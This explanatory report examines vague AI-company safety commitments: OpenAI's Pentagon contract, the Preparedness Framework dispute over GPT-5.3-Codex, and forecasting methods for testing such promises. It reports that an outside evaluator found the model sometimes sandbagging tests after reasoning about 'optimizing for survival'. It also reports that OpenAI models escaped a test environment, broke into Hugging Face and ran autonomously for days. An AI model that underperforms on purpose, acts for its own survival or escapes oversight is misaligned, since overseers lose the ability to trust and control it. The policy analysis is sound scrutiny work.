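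The third protection was OpenAI's own staff. Engineers with security clearances would help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop", so they might notice misuse that software missed. But an engineer who discovered a secret surveillance programme would risk their career, and possibly prosecution, by exposing it. The cleared staff would also be few compared with the Pentagon's more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. Altman told staff at a meeting that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

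OpenAI's fourth reply was that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon could not gain new powers over the system by rewriting them. The excerpt supports this only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date, 25 January 2023. It cites the surveillance laws by the years in which Congress passed them, which doesn't show whether later amendments count, and it gives no date for "all lawful purposes". Mulligan said that OpenAI had "intended" the phrase to mean the law when the contract was signed. The guest post, which was informed by consultation with an expert in national security law, called that a highly non-standard interpretation.

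Tying the ban to the law as it stands today would still leave a large gap, because the ban would apply only where the rules require human control. The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has called "appropriate" a flexible term. The critics found no law that bans fully autonomous weapons outright.

Finally, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract". Tillipman objected that ending a contract doesn't undo misuse. Ending it might not even be possible, because officials had reportedly considered using government powers to keep Anthropic's model until they had a replacement.

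Unclear wording also makes it riskier for OpenAI to terminate the contract. A commenter replying to *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on the forum LessWrong asked whether OpenAI would dare to terminate if it had a 50%, or even a 20%, chance of losing in court. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI would lose $30 million in business by staying in the contract after a violation, and would owe $100 million in damages if it left and a court found no violation. Ignoring other costs, it would be better off leaving only if its chance of losing in court was below 30%. A clear ban might put that chance at 10%, while the word "intentionally" might raise it to 50%, giving the government less reason to fear that OpenAI would leave.

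### What the amendment fixed

The amendment answered the first and most specific objection. The original text restricted the handling of "private information". Axios noted that this would have left location, browsing and financial data from commercial brokers available. The new text explicitly mentions commercially acquired data. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, called it "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance" (Nolan, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, 2026). Tillipman also thought the new text was better, despite the problem with "intentionally".

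The first new sentence also broadens the ban in a way that got less attention, because on its face it forbids intentional surveillance of even one American. OpenAI's red line and its critics both concerned *mass* surveillance, and the original clause restricted only "unconstrained" monitoring, but the new sentence contains neither word. To avoid the ban, the Pentagon would have to rely on the words "intentionally", "surveillance" and "consistent with applicable laws".

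OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. Laperruque considered this a meaningful restriction, given how much purchased data those agencies use. But the restriction doesn't appear in the two sentences of new contract language, and Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract. OpenAI's post says that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote that it would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". Either way, the company and the Pentagon could lift the restriction without asking anyone else.

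The restriction may also cover less than it seems to. Mulligan listed the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as excluded. Laperruque asked whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf, or use the system through a joint task force. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* found that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract didn't contradict the announcement. But officers including Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, have led Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time, and many readers would probably have expected the exclusion to cover both.

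The amendment did not answer the objections about incidental data and later searches, and may have strengthened the first by adding "intentionally" and "deliberate". It did not define its main terms or explain how OpenAI would enforce them. Bullock pointed out that the amendment did not address autonomous weapons, and was not presented as doing so.

The Pentagon's reasons for accepting a limit on purchased data in March, after apparently refusing to give Anthropic one in February, are also unclear. Public pressure may have changed its mind, or the two proposals may have differed. Michael said that Anthropic's wording would have prevented the department's employees from searching LinkedIn or using public databases to recruit, which would be a legitimate reason to reject it. But officials may have accepted OpenAI's version because they thought it left them free to do what they wanted. A Pentagon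 official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". In the same period, a State Department official wrote that the contract permits "all lawful use", according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Prof. Alan Rozenshtein Interviewed by The Atlantic About Pentagon’s Deal With OpenAI* (2026).

Some people at OpenAI were also cautious about the result. Barak saw the deal as a chance to make progress on protecting democracy from AI, but wrote that it was too soon to "declare victory".

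The critics' work had an effect. Before the amendment, the guest post on Astral Codex Ten suggested asking OpenAI whether its models would help with "bulk analysis of Americans' data purchased from third parties". The question was about a specific act, and the company soon negotiated contract language on that subject. If critics had only complained that the contract was vague, OpenAI could more easily have responded with another general assurance.

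### The documents released in September

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government under the Freedom of Information Act. The government had blacked out much of the text.

The papers show that OpenAI's classified deal was an update to its July 2025 prototype agreement, which partly answers Tillipman's question about the type of contract. Anthropic's agreement from the same month was an Other Transaction, so OpenAI's probably was too. If so, the remedies would depend on terms that the public still hasn't seen.

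The released documents also partly confirm what OpenAI had said about its staff. A version dated 27 February provides for company engineers who would help government employees set up and use the system, and who could work in "warfighting support settings". The visible text is about helping the military use the product, not about checking for violations. A section headed "System Oversight" might cover such checks, but the government redacted all of it. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

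Another document was more embarrassing for OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a contract version, P00003, required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicated that the company had agreed to an expanded version of P00003. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said "minimal refusal rates" probably meant "little or no safeguards".

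OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement did not include it. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. The correct version appears not to have been made public by early December.

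The two official denials differ in scope. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That could be true even if OpenAI signed the clause on 6 February and the parties replaced it on 27 February. Evans's denial is much broader, because he said that OpenAI had rejected the language and never agreed to it. The February version has a section with the same heading as the disputed one, but its text is redacted, so outsiders cannot check either statement. The Intercept disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to examine its interpretation carefully, but not to doubt the government lawyer's reversal.

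Even if the denials are accurate, the clause is evidence about the Pentagon's aims, because OpenAI attributes the draft to the department. The draft fits Tillipman's argument in March that the Pentagon might treat a model's refusals as an obstacle to lawful use. By OpenAI's account, the company was able to reject such a demand and still get a contract.

So far, the critics have shown that the published wording leaves gaps and that the Pentagon had a motive to want them, but neither they nor the documents show that anyone has exploited those gaps. The visible text doesn't reveal whether the Pentagon has analysed purchased data on Americans with OpenAI's models, or how it interprets "intentionally". OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all three red lines. The lack of a known violation is weak evidence that the limits work, because the system runs on classified networks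 and outsiders would probably learn of a violation only through a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

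## The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Most of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is secret, but the company's safety framework has been public since April 2025. One passage can be read in two ways. This made no difference for almost ten months, because OpenAI had not classed any model as dangerous enough for the passage to apply. That changed on 5 February 2026, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and said the same day which reading it had meant.

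### One row of a table

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. For each level, a table lists the capability that qualifies, the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires. This is a shortened version of the row for High capability in cybersecurity.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale |
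| Risk | Attackers could automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's controls could also stop it tracking and limiting other risks |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse "for external deployment"; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; help with cyberdefence |

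A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. It might copy itself off the company's computers or sabotage research. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, since readers could take it to require safeguards against misalignment before any such model was used internally. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence of such autonomy in this model. It also acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked the model's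 actions only afterwards, would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which the framework requires OpenAI to assess its safeguards.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore also SB 53, a new California law. It argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law and that the group had misinterpreted the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

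Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the law, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, adding that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had looked into the matter and found the company's explanations unconvincing.

### Which reading fits the text better

The critics can point out that the safeguards column doesn't mention autonomy. The item on misalignment has its own condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so the drafters knew how to limit a safeguard when they wanted to. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in another column, in a sentence about what certain models could do, and it doesn't grammatically apply to the list of safeguards.

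OpenAI can answer that the cells in a table row should be read together. In this row, only the risk involving long-range autonomy clearly calls for safeguards against misalignment. Elsewhere, the framework tells staff to work out how a risk could plausibly arise in a particular deployment and then choose safeguards to address it. If a model can't act alone for long, safeguards against misalignment may have nothing to prevent.

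A second table gives OpenAI some further support. The "potential response" it lists for long-range autonomy is to require a misalignment safeguards report for any model that is also High or Critical in some category, which suggests that the drafters saw autonomy as the trigger. But the second table would have a purpose under the critics' reading too. The first table requires no misalignment safeguards for a model that is High only in biology, so the second would add them if that model were also autonomous.

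An appendix supports the critics' reading. It lists five claims OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which tests of long-range autonomy can support. If a High model needed these safeguards only when it had long-range autonomy, OpenAI could never truthfully make this claim for a model that needed them. Under the critics' reading, every model that is High in cybersecurity needs the safeguards, and OpenAI can use the claim to meet that requirement by showing that the model cannot act alone.

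The critics' reading therefore explains more of the document, and the rule that ambiguous wording counts against its drafter would also favour that reading. OpenAI's reading is weaker but defensible. The two readings differ most when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. Under the critics' reading, OpenAI has to show that the model lacks autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading, the company has no duty until it finds that the model has autonomy.

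### A trigger that nobody could measure

OpenAI did not know for certain how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. In April 2025 it had committed to investing in rigorous tests for long-range autonomy. Ten months later, it acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this capability and was relying on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests models on command-line tasks. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for the previous Codex model. The system card doesn't specify what score would have counted as long-range autonomy.

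Other results were mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI itself took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. However, it solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's separate test of multi-stage attacks.

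OpenAI also treated its uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level, but decided that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI's experts saw a 30% chance that the model had long-range autonomy. The cybersecurity rule would then require the safeguards, but the autonomy rule would not. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have treated the model as having long-range autonomy until it could rule this out.

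OpenAI could reply that the model had passed all three of its cybersecurity tests, while the company had no such result for autonomy. That was partly because it had not finished developing the autonomy tests. A company can delay a duty that begins only after a positive test by taking longer to develop the test.

OpenAI also wrote the condition, explained what it meant, chose the proxies and judged the results. Nolan quotes a spokesperson saying that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding on autonomy. OpenAI's leadership appoints that group and can make decisions without it, although the board can reverse those decisions.

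The missing safeguards may not have made this release much more dangerous. OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that the model had a low propensity for misalignment, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found low rates of covert deception. But Apollo found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models and sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, in some cases after reasoning about "optimizing for survival".

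### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and allowed California to enforce frameworks that had been voluntary. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), these developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. These are risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

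The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

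The good-faith exemption would probably help OpenAI defend its statement that it had complied, since its reading of the framework has some support in the text and it disclosed that reading. But the exemption covers only statements, and as the committee describes the law, complying with the framework is a separate duty. A company that honestly misread its own framework could still have violated that duty. A judge, rather than OpenAI, could then decide what the row in the table means, but only if the attorney general sued.

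OpenAI could also have changed the row. The law lets a company amend its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Amending the row openly before the release would have avoided most of the legal risk, but OpenAI would have had to admit that it was loosening a safeguard. OpenAI called its note a clarification, which implied that there was no change to justify.

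### Does the law reward vaguer frameworks?

If the row had read "consider safeguards against misalignment where appropriate", OpenAI could have released the model with little risk of violating its framework. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI broke the law, but he is uneasy that SB 53 punishes the company for making good commitments and for admitting that it had not met them. He also thinks the fines are too small to matter and writes that he would not have delayed the release by even a day to avoid them.

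Anthropic may already have responded to this incentive. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the company's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy is not covered by the law. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which made the complaint against OpenAI. Her example shows that a company can separate its legal commitments from its more ambitious ones, but not that Anthropic would have promised more without the law.

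The ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader argued that it gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that companies can't stay silent, because the law requires them to publish a framework and a summary of their risk assessments for each new model. The first reader answered that this requirement doesn't apply to interviews and blog posts, where companies can still say less.

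The law does require a framework to describe certain things, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risks from internal use. But it doesn't set a standard for any of these, so a company can cover every subject without promising much on any of them. Gallagher cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who says this flexibility is arguably a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right standards. She accepts that legislators probably shouldn't write the technical rules, but doesn't think the companies should either. She points out that in American accounting, an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board.

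Ball's argument is a good reason not to write detailed technical rules into a statute, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that a company faces more legal risk under the law for a specific promise than for a vague one. For now, a company has to weigh that risk against any trust it gains by being specific.

### From GPT-5.3-Codex to the California lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that a model "clearly has long-range autonomy" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). The incident removed OpenAI's earlier reason for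 saying the safeguards weren't needed, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought that a plain reading of this criterion covered the attack, but acknowledged that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about whether the models had reached Critical.

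On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the attack. It now monitored all agentic uses of Astra for misalignment and could interrupt risky activity, which its monitoring in February could not do. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, but did not pause all development. In the post, OpenAI doesn't explain whether "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger the promised halt, or whether it thought the new measures had already satisfied its condition for continuing.

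California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it strictly controlled its experiments, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", as summarised in The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

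By early December, the state appeared to have taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex itself, and OpenAI appeared not to have published the clearer wording it promised in February. OpenAI's framework commits it only to "review and potentially update" the text at least once a year, so the company could meet that commitment with a private review that changes nothing.

### What a reader could have flagged in 2025

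OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the April version, promised "clearer operational guidance". That same month, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the AI Lab Watch scorecard, found a gap in the framework from its text alone. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he wrote that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger safeguards against misalignment, that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability" for triggering them, and that the framework was unclear. He also doubted whether OpenAI would measure long-range autonomy, and noted that its promise to publish test results did not mention such capabilities.

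His post is awkward for both sides. Calvin and Mowshowitz found the text unambiguous, but he had found it unclear long before the dispute began, even though he was a critic who called OpenAI "very untrustworthy". OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had only recently realised the wording was ambiguous, but he had pointed this out in public ten months earlier.

A reader in 2025 could see from the framework that a condition appeared in one column and not in the next, and that it depended on an ability OpenAI did not yet know how to measure. The reader could not have known which model would first reach High, or when, but could still have asked the company, "If a model is High in cybersecurity and you can't tell whether it has long-range autonomy, will you require safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company?" At that point OpenAI could have answered yes or no without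 delaying a release.

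## How forecasters turn vague statements into testable questions

Forecasters have to settle what would count as a yes before they give a probability. In 2025, for example, "Will OpenAI follow its framework?" was a poor question for estimating how likely the company was to use the gap in that framework. Suppose two forecasters both expected OpenAI to release a model rated High in cybersecurity without safeguards against misalignment. One could have put the chance of compliance at 95% using OpenAI's reading, and the other at 5% using the critics' reading, even though they disagreed only about how to read one row of a table.

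### How likely is "likely"?

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls an American intelligence estimate from March 1951 that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department planner asked him what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

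Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of standard phrases. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%. They also ruled that nobody should modify the word "possible", which would have banned "serious possibility". Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" objected that this gave language a false precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent never got the table adopted, but he thought phrases like "may well" let writers hint at odds they could not defend.

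Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* to see how far they agreed on what such expressions mean.

| Expression | Most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Expect | 80% | 64% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

About a third of respondents also refused to put a range on "significant" or "substantial", two words that often appear in safety policies.

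Even "likely" is less settled than the table suggests. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites an older study in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. Reassuring phrases can be even less settled. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces survey results in which the typical answer for "highly unlikely" was 5%, but the answers were more spread out than those for "likely".

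People split into two groups over the word "possible", with one reading it as close to 0% and the other as close to 50%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to such words. The models gave "possible" an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people, and tended to rate "unlikely" as more probable than people do. A reviewer who asks a model what "a possible risk" conveys may therefore get a higher figure than the public would give.

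### The clairvoyance test

Replacing "likely" with "70%" doesn't help if nobody knows what the 70% refers to. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Stael von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) describes a test that uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future but makes no judgements. A question is clear enough if the clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

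"The price of wheat in 1980" is too vague, because the clairvoyant would need to know the kind of wheat, the quantity, the date, the exchange, and whether to give the buying or selling price. The manual replaces it with the closing price of 10,000 bushels on a particular day at a Chicago exchange.

The invented promise, "We will not release a model that poses severe risk without appropriate safeguards," also fails the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant could describe every safeguard and every customer, but could not tell whether the safeguards were "appropriate" or whether giving forty customers access counted as a "release".

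Some subjects are too broad for a single clear question. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, recommends splitting them into several questions. For example, "Will the US decline as a world power?" can be replaced by questions such as whether the country will lose first place in a ranking of national economies. Each answer covers only part of the original subject, but forecasters can check it.

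### When a question's letter and spirit come apart

Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, asked in 2025 whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the answer would be yes if authentic photographs or video showed him in a suit between 22 May and 30 June, with the outcome based on a "consensus of credible reporting".

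On 24 June Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several major news outlets called this a suit, and Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* pointed out that an official Polymarket account had too. Others objected that the outfit lacked traditional elements such as a tie.

Polymarket leaves such disputes to a separate system, UMA. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit, and anyone else can challenge it by doing the same. If the dispute continues, UMA token holders vote. In this case, they ruled that the answer was no. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) puts the trading volume at more than $200 million. Traders accused large token holders of manipulating the vote, which UMA's co-founder denied.

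The ruling had a precedent. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* notes that in May UMA had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit. But the market's criteria, which specified the dates, the evidence and the source, did not define "suit", the word the outcome depended on. The merger agreement in Akorn had the same weakness.

In another case, Polymarket interpreted a question more loosely than its wording suggested. Tim Craig of DL News reports that a $7 million question about a mineral deal between Ukraine and the United States resolved to yes in March 2025, although the two countries had no official agreement.

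People can also write unclear questions when no large sum is at stake and nobody wants to mislead. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells. Near the deadline at the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant". An arbiter had to settle the dispute and make the terms more precise.

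Question writers now try to prevent such disputes. Metaculus asks them to decide borderline cases in advance, name a second source in case the first disappears, and leave the ruling to the site's administrators instead of the question's author. Its *Question Approval Checklist* adds that the headline should not claim more or less than the detailed criteria. It also warns against questions that depend on someone using particular words, such as when a losing candidate will "concede". People under pressure to say something often choose a vaguer phrase.

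Detailed rules take time to write and can still miss the point of a question. *Systematizing Epistemics*, a forum discussion of how to resolve forecasts, contrasts writing such rules with stating the general intention and setting up a procedure for deciding the details later. The second approach depends on a judge whom both sides trust.

Unclear wording does not always lead to a dispute. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed questions among about 140,000 on Polymarket, or 0.4%. They then gave four language models the rules of 549 disputed questions and 549 undisputed ones, and asked which would be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes depend more on later events, such as conflicting news reports, than on wording. The models may have missed what was wrong with the rules, but the result is still a reason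 not to treat every gap as a likely dispute.

### Three questions from one promise

Suppose the invented company publishes its promise about severe risk on 1 January 2027. A forecaster could write three questions about it, each covering all of 2027.

| Question | The answer is yes if | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Literal breach | The company puts a model on general sale after rating it a severe risk itself, and no safeguard against that risk is operating | The company's safety reports and release announcements |
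| Conduct against the ordinary reading | Anyone outside the company, including a preview customer or a government, has access to a model that the company or a government tester has rated a severe risk, and no safeguard against that risk is operating | The same documents, government test reports, and documents published by news organisations |
| Amendment | The company deletes the promise, or changes it or a definition it relies on, to allow something that the January text forbids | Archived copies of every version |

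The first two questions use the 1 January wording, so the company cannot change the answers by editing its policy in March. The kind of survey described earlier could show whether the second question matches what most of the audience understood.

Three people with no ties to the company, its rivals or its critics would decide all three questions by majority vote no later than 31 March 2028. If they found no public evidence of an act, they would answer no. An answer of no would not prove that the company had kept its promise, because a preview might have stayed secret.

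Any literal breach of the promise also violates its ordinary reading, so the difference between the two probabilities is the chance that the company does something most readers thought the promise ruled out, without literally breaking it. If a forecaster gives 2% to a literal breach and 10% to a violation of the ordinary reading, that chance is 8%.

### Measuring vagueness with invented outcomes

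Before using these questions, the forecaster can test them on a group of readers. Each reader gets the same invented outcomes and, before any discussion, writes down whether the company broke its original promise, then how the second question should resolve. If they discuss the outcomes first, they may approve a shared wording without noticing that they disagree, as Kent's board did.

One simple measure of disagreement is the chance that two readers picked at random give different answers. For example, if ten readers split six to four, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 53%.

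| Invented outcome | Readers who say the promise was broken | Pairs that disagree | Readers who answer yes to the second question | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty customers get a preview with no safeguards | 6 of 10 | 53% | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| The model goes on sale with a filter that testers bypass in an hour | 5 of 10 | 56% | 1 of 10 | 20% |
| The company removes the safeguards a month after launch | 7 of 10 | 47% | 9 of 10 | 20% |
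| The model goes on general sale with no safeguards | 10 of 10 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 0% |

Average disagreement falls from 39% for the promise to 10% for the question, so the question is much clearer. But a clearer question isn't always better. In the filter case, half of the readers thought the company had broken its promise, yet nearly all agreed that the question should resolve to no because a safeguard was technically operating. The forecaster could add a fourth question about safeguards that fail an outside test.

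Changing one detail at a time can help show why readers disagree. If more of them object as the preview grows from one customer to forty to ten thousand, "release" probably has a vague boundary. If the same people object however many customers there are, readers may be using two different meanings of the word.

### Estimating the chance that a company uses a gap

A company uses a loophole only if the promise comes due, the company wants a way out, the wording allows what it wants to do, and no one outside the company stops it. In the dispute over OpenAI's framework, the promise took almost ten months to come due.

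The forecaster can estimate each step and multiply the results:

P(use) = P(trigger) × P(wants exit | trigger) × P(wording allows it | trigger, wants exit) × P(no check stops it | all of these)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that the company builds a severe-risk model in 2027. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it will want to give outsiders access before the safeguards are ready. If it wants to, there is a 60% chance that the wording of its safety statement allows a suitable way to do so. If the wording allows it, there is a 70% chance that no regulator, customer or journalist prevents it. The chance that the company uses the loophole is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 8.4%.

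Each figure after the first must be a conditional probability, meaning the chance of one thing given that others have happened. A company with no dangerous model has little reason to want an exit. If it would want one only 5% of the time in that case, its overall chance of wanting an exit would be 23%. A forecaster who used this figure instead of 50% would get a final answer of 3.9%, less than half the correct one. The third step also depends on the second, since a company that wants an exit can look for an act that the wording permits.

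Stael von Holstein and Matheson recommend the same approach for business forecasts. Someone predicting a new product's sales may find it easier to make two estimates, one assuming a competitor launches a similar product and one assuming it doesn't.

The formula also shows how much a clarification would help. If the company confirmed in writing that previews count as releases, the third figure might fall from 60% to 20%, and the final answer from 8.4% to 2.8%. But small errors compound, so if all four original figures were ten points too low, the right answer would be 16.8%, twice the estimate. The formula leaves out other ways of escaping the promise, such as amending it openly, which the third question covers.

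### Scoring past readings

Forecasters can learn whether to trust their estimates by comparing them with what happened. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* reports that foreign policy experts studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock were generally overconfident. Weather forecasters did better. It rained about 70% of the times they gave a 70% chance of rain.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

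Suppose a reviewer found ten gaps in old safety statements, and companies later used two of them. A cynic who gave each gap an 80% chance of being used would get a Brier score of 0.52, where lower is better. Someone who gave each a 20% chance would score 0.16. A reviewer who gave 60% to the two that companies used and 10% to the other eight would score 0.04, and scoring that well over many more cases would be good evidence of skill. The calculation has to include the eight unused gaps, because the cynic would score best on the two used gaps alone.

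Most published criticisms of safety statements give no probability, so scoring them involves guesswork. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in April 2025 that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment. In Wark's survey, "probably" meant 60% to 80%, so 70% is a reasonable estimate. If he was predicting what OpenAI would do, his Brier score is 0.49, because the safeguards were not triggered. If he was predicting what the framework would require, and the critics are right, his score is 0.09, where lower is better. Even if he had given a number, the forecast would have needed criteria stating which of these it predicted.

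### Real forecasts about AI companies

People have made some forecasts of this kind about AI companies, but most are about whether companies will make new commitments or change their organisation. Three Metaculus questions have resolved, including *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), which was about promises to share extremely large profits with the rest of the world.

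| Forecast | Probability given | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A major AI company commits to a windfall clause by 2025 | 1% | No | 0.0001 |
| Three or more leading AI labs jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026 | 10% in mid-2025 | No | 0.01 |
| A leading AI lab has no internal safety team in 2026 | 64% in September 2025 | Yes | 0.13 |

The average is about 0.05, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The forecasters also gave these probabilities at different lengths of time before the deadlines, and they could anticipate the first two answers.

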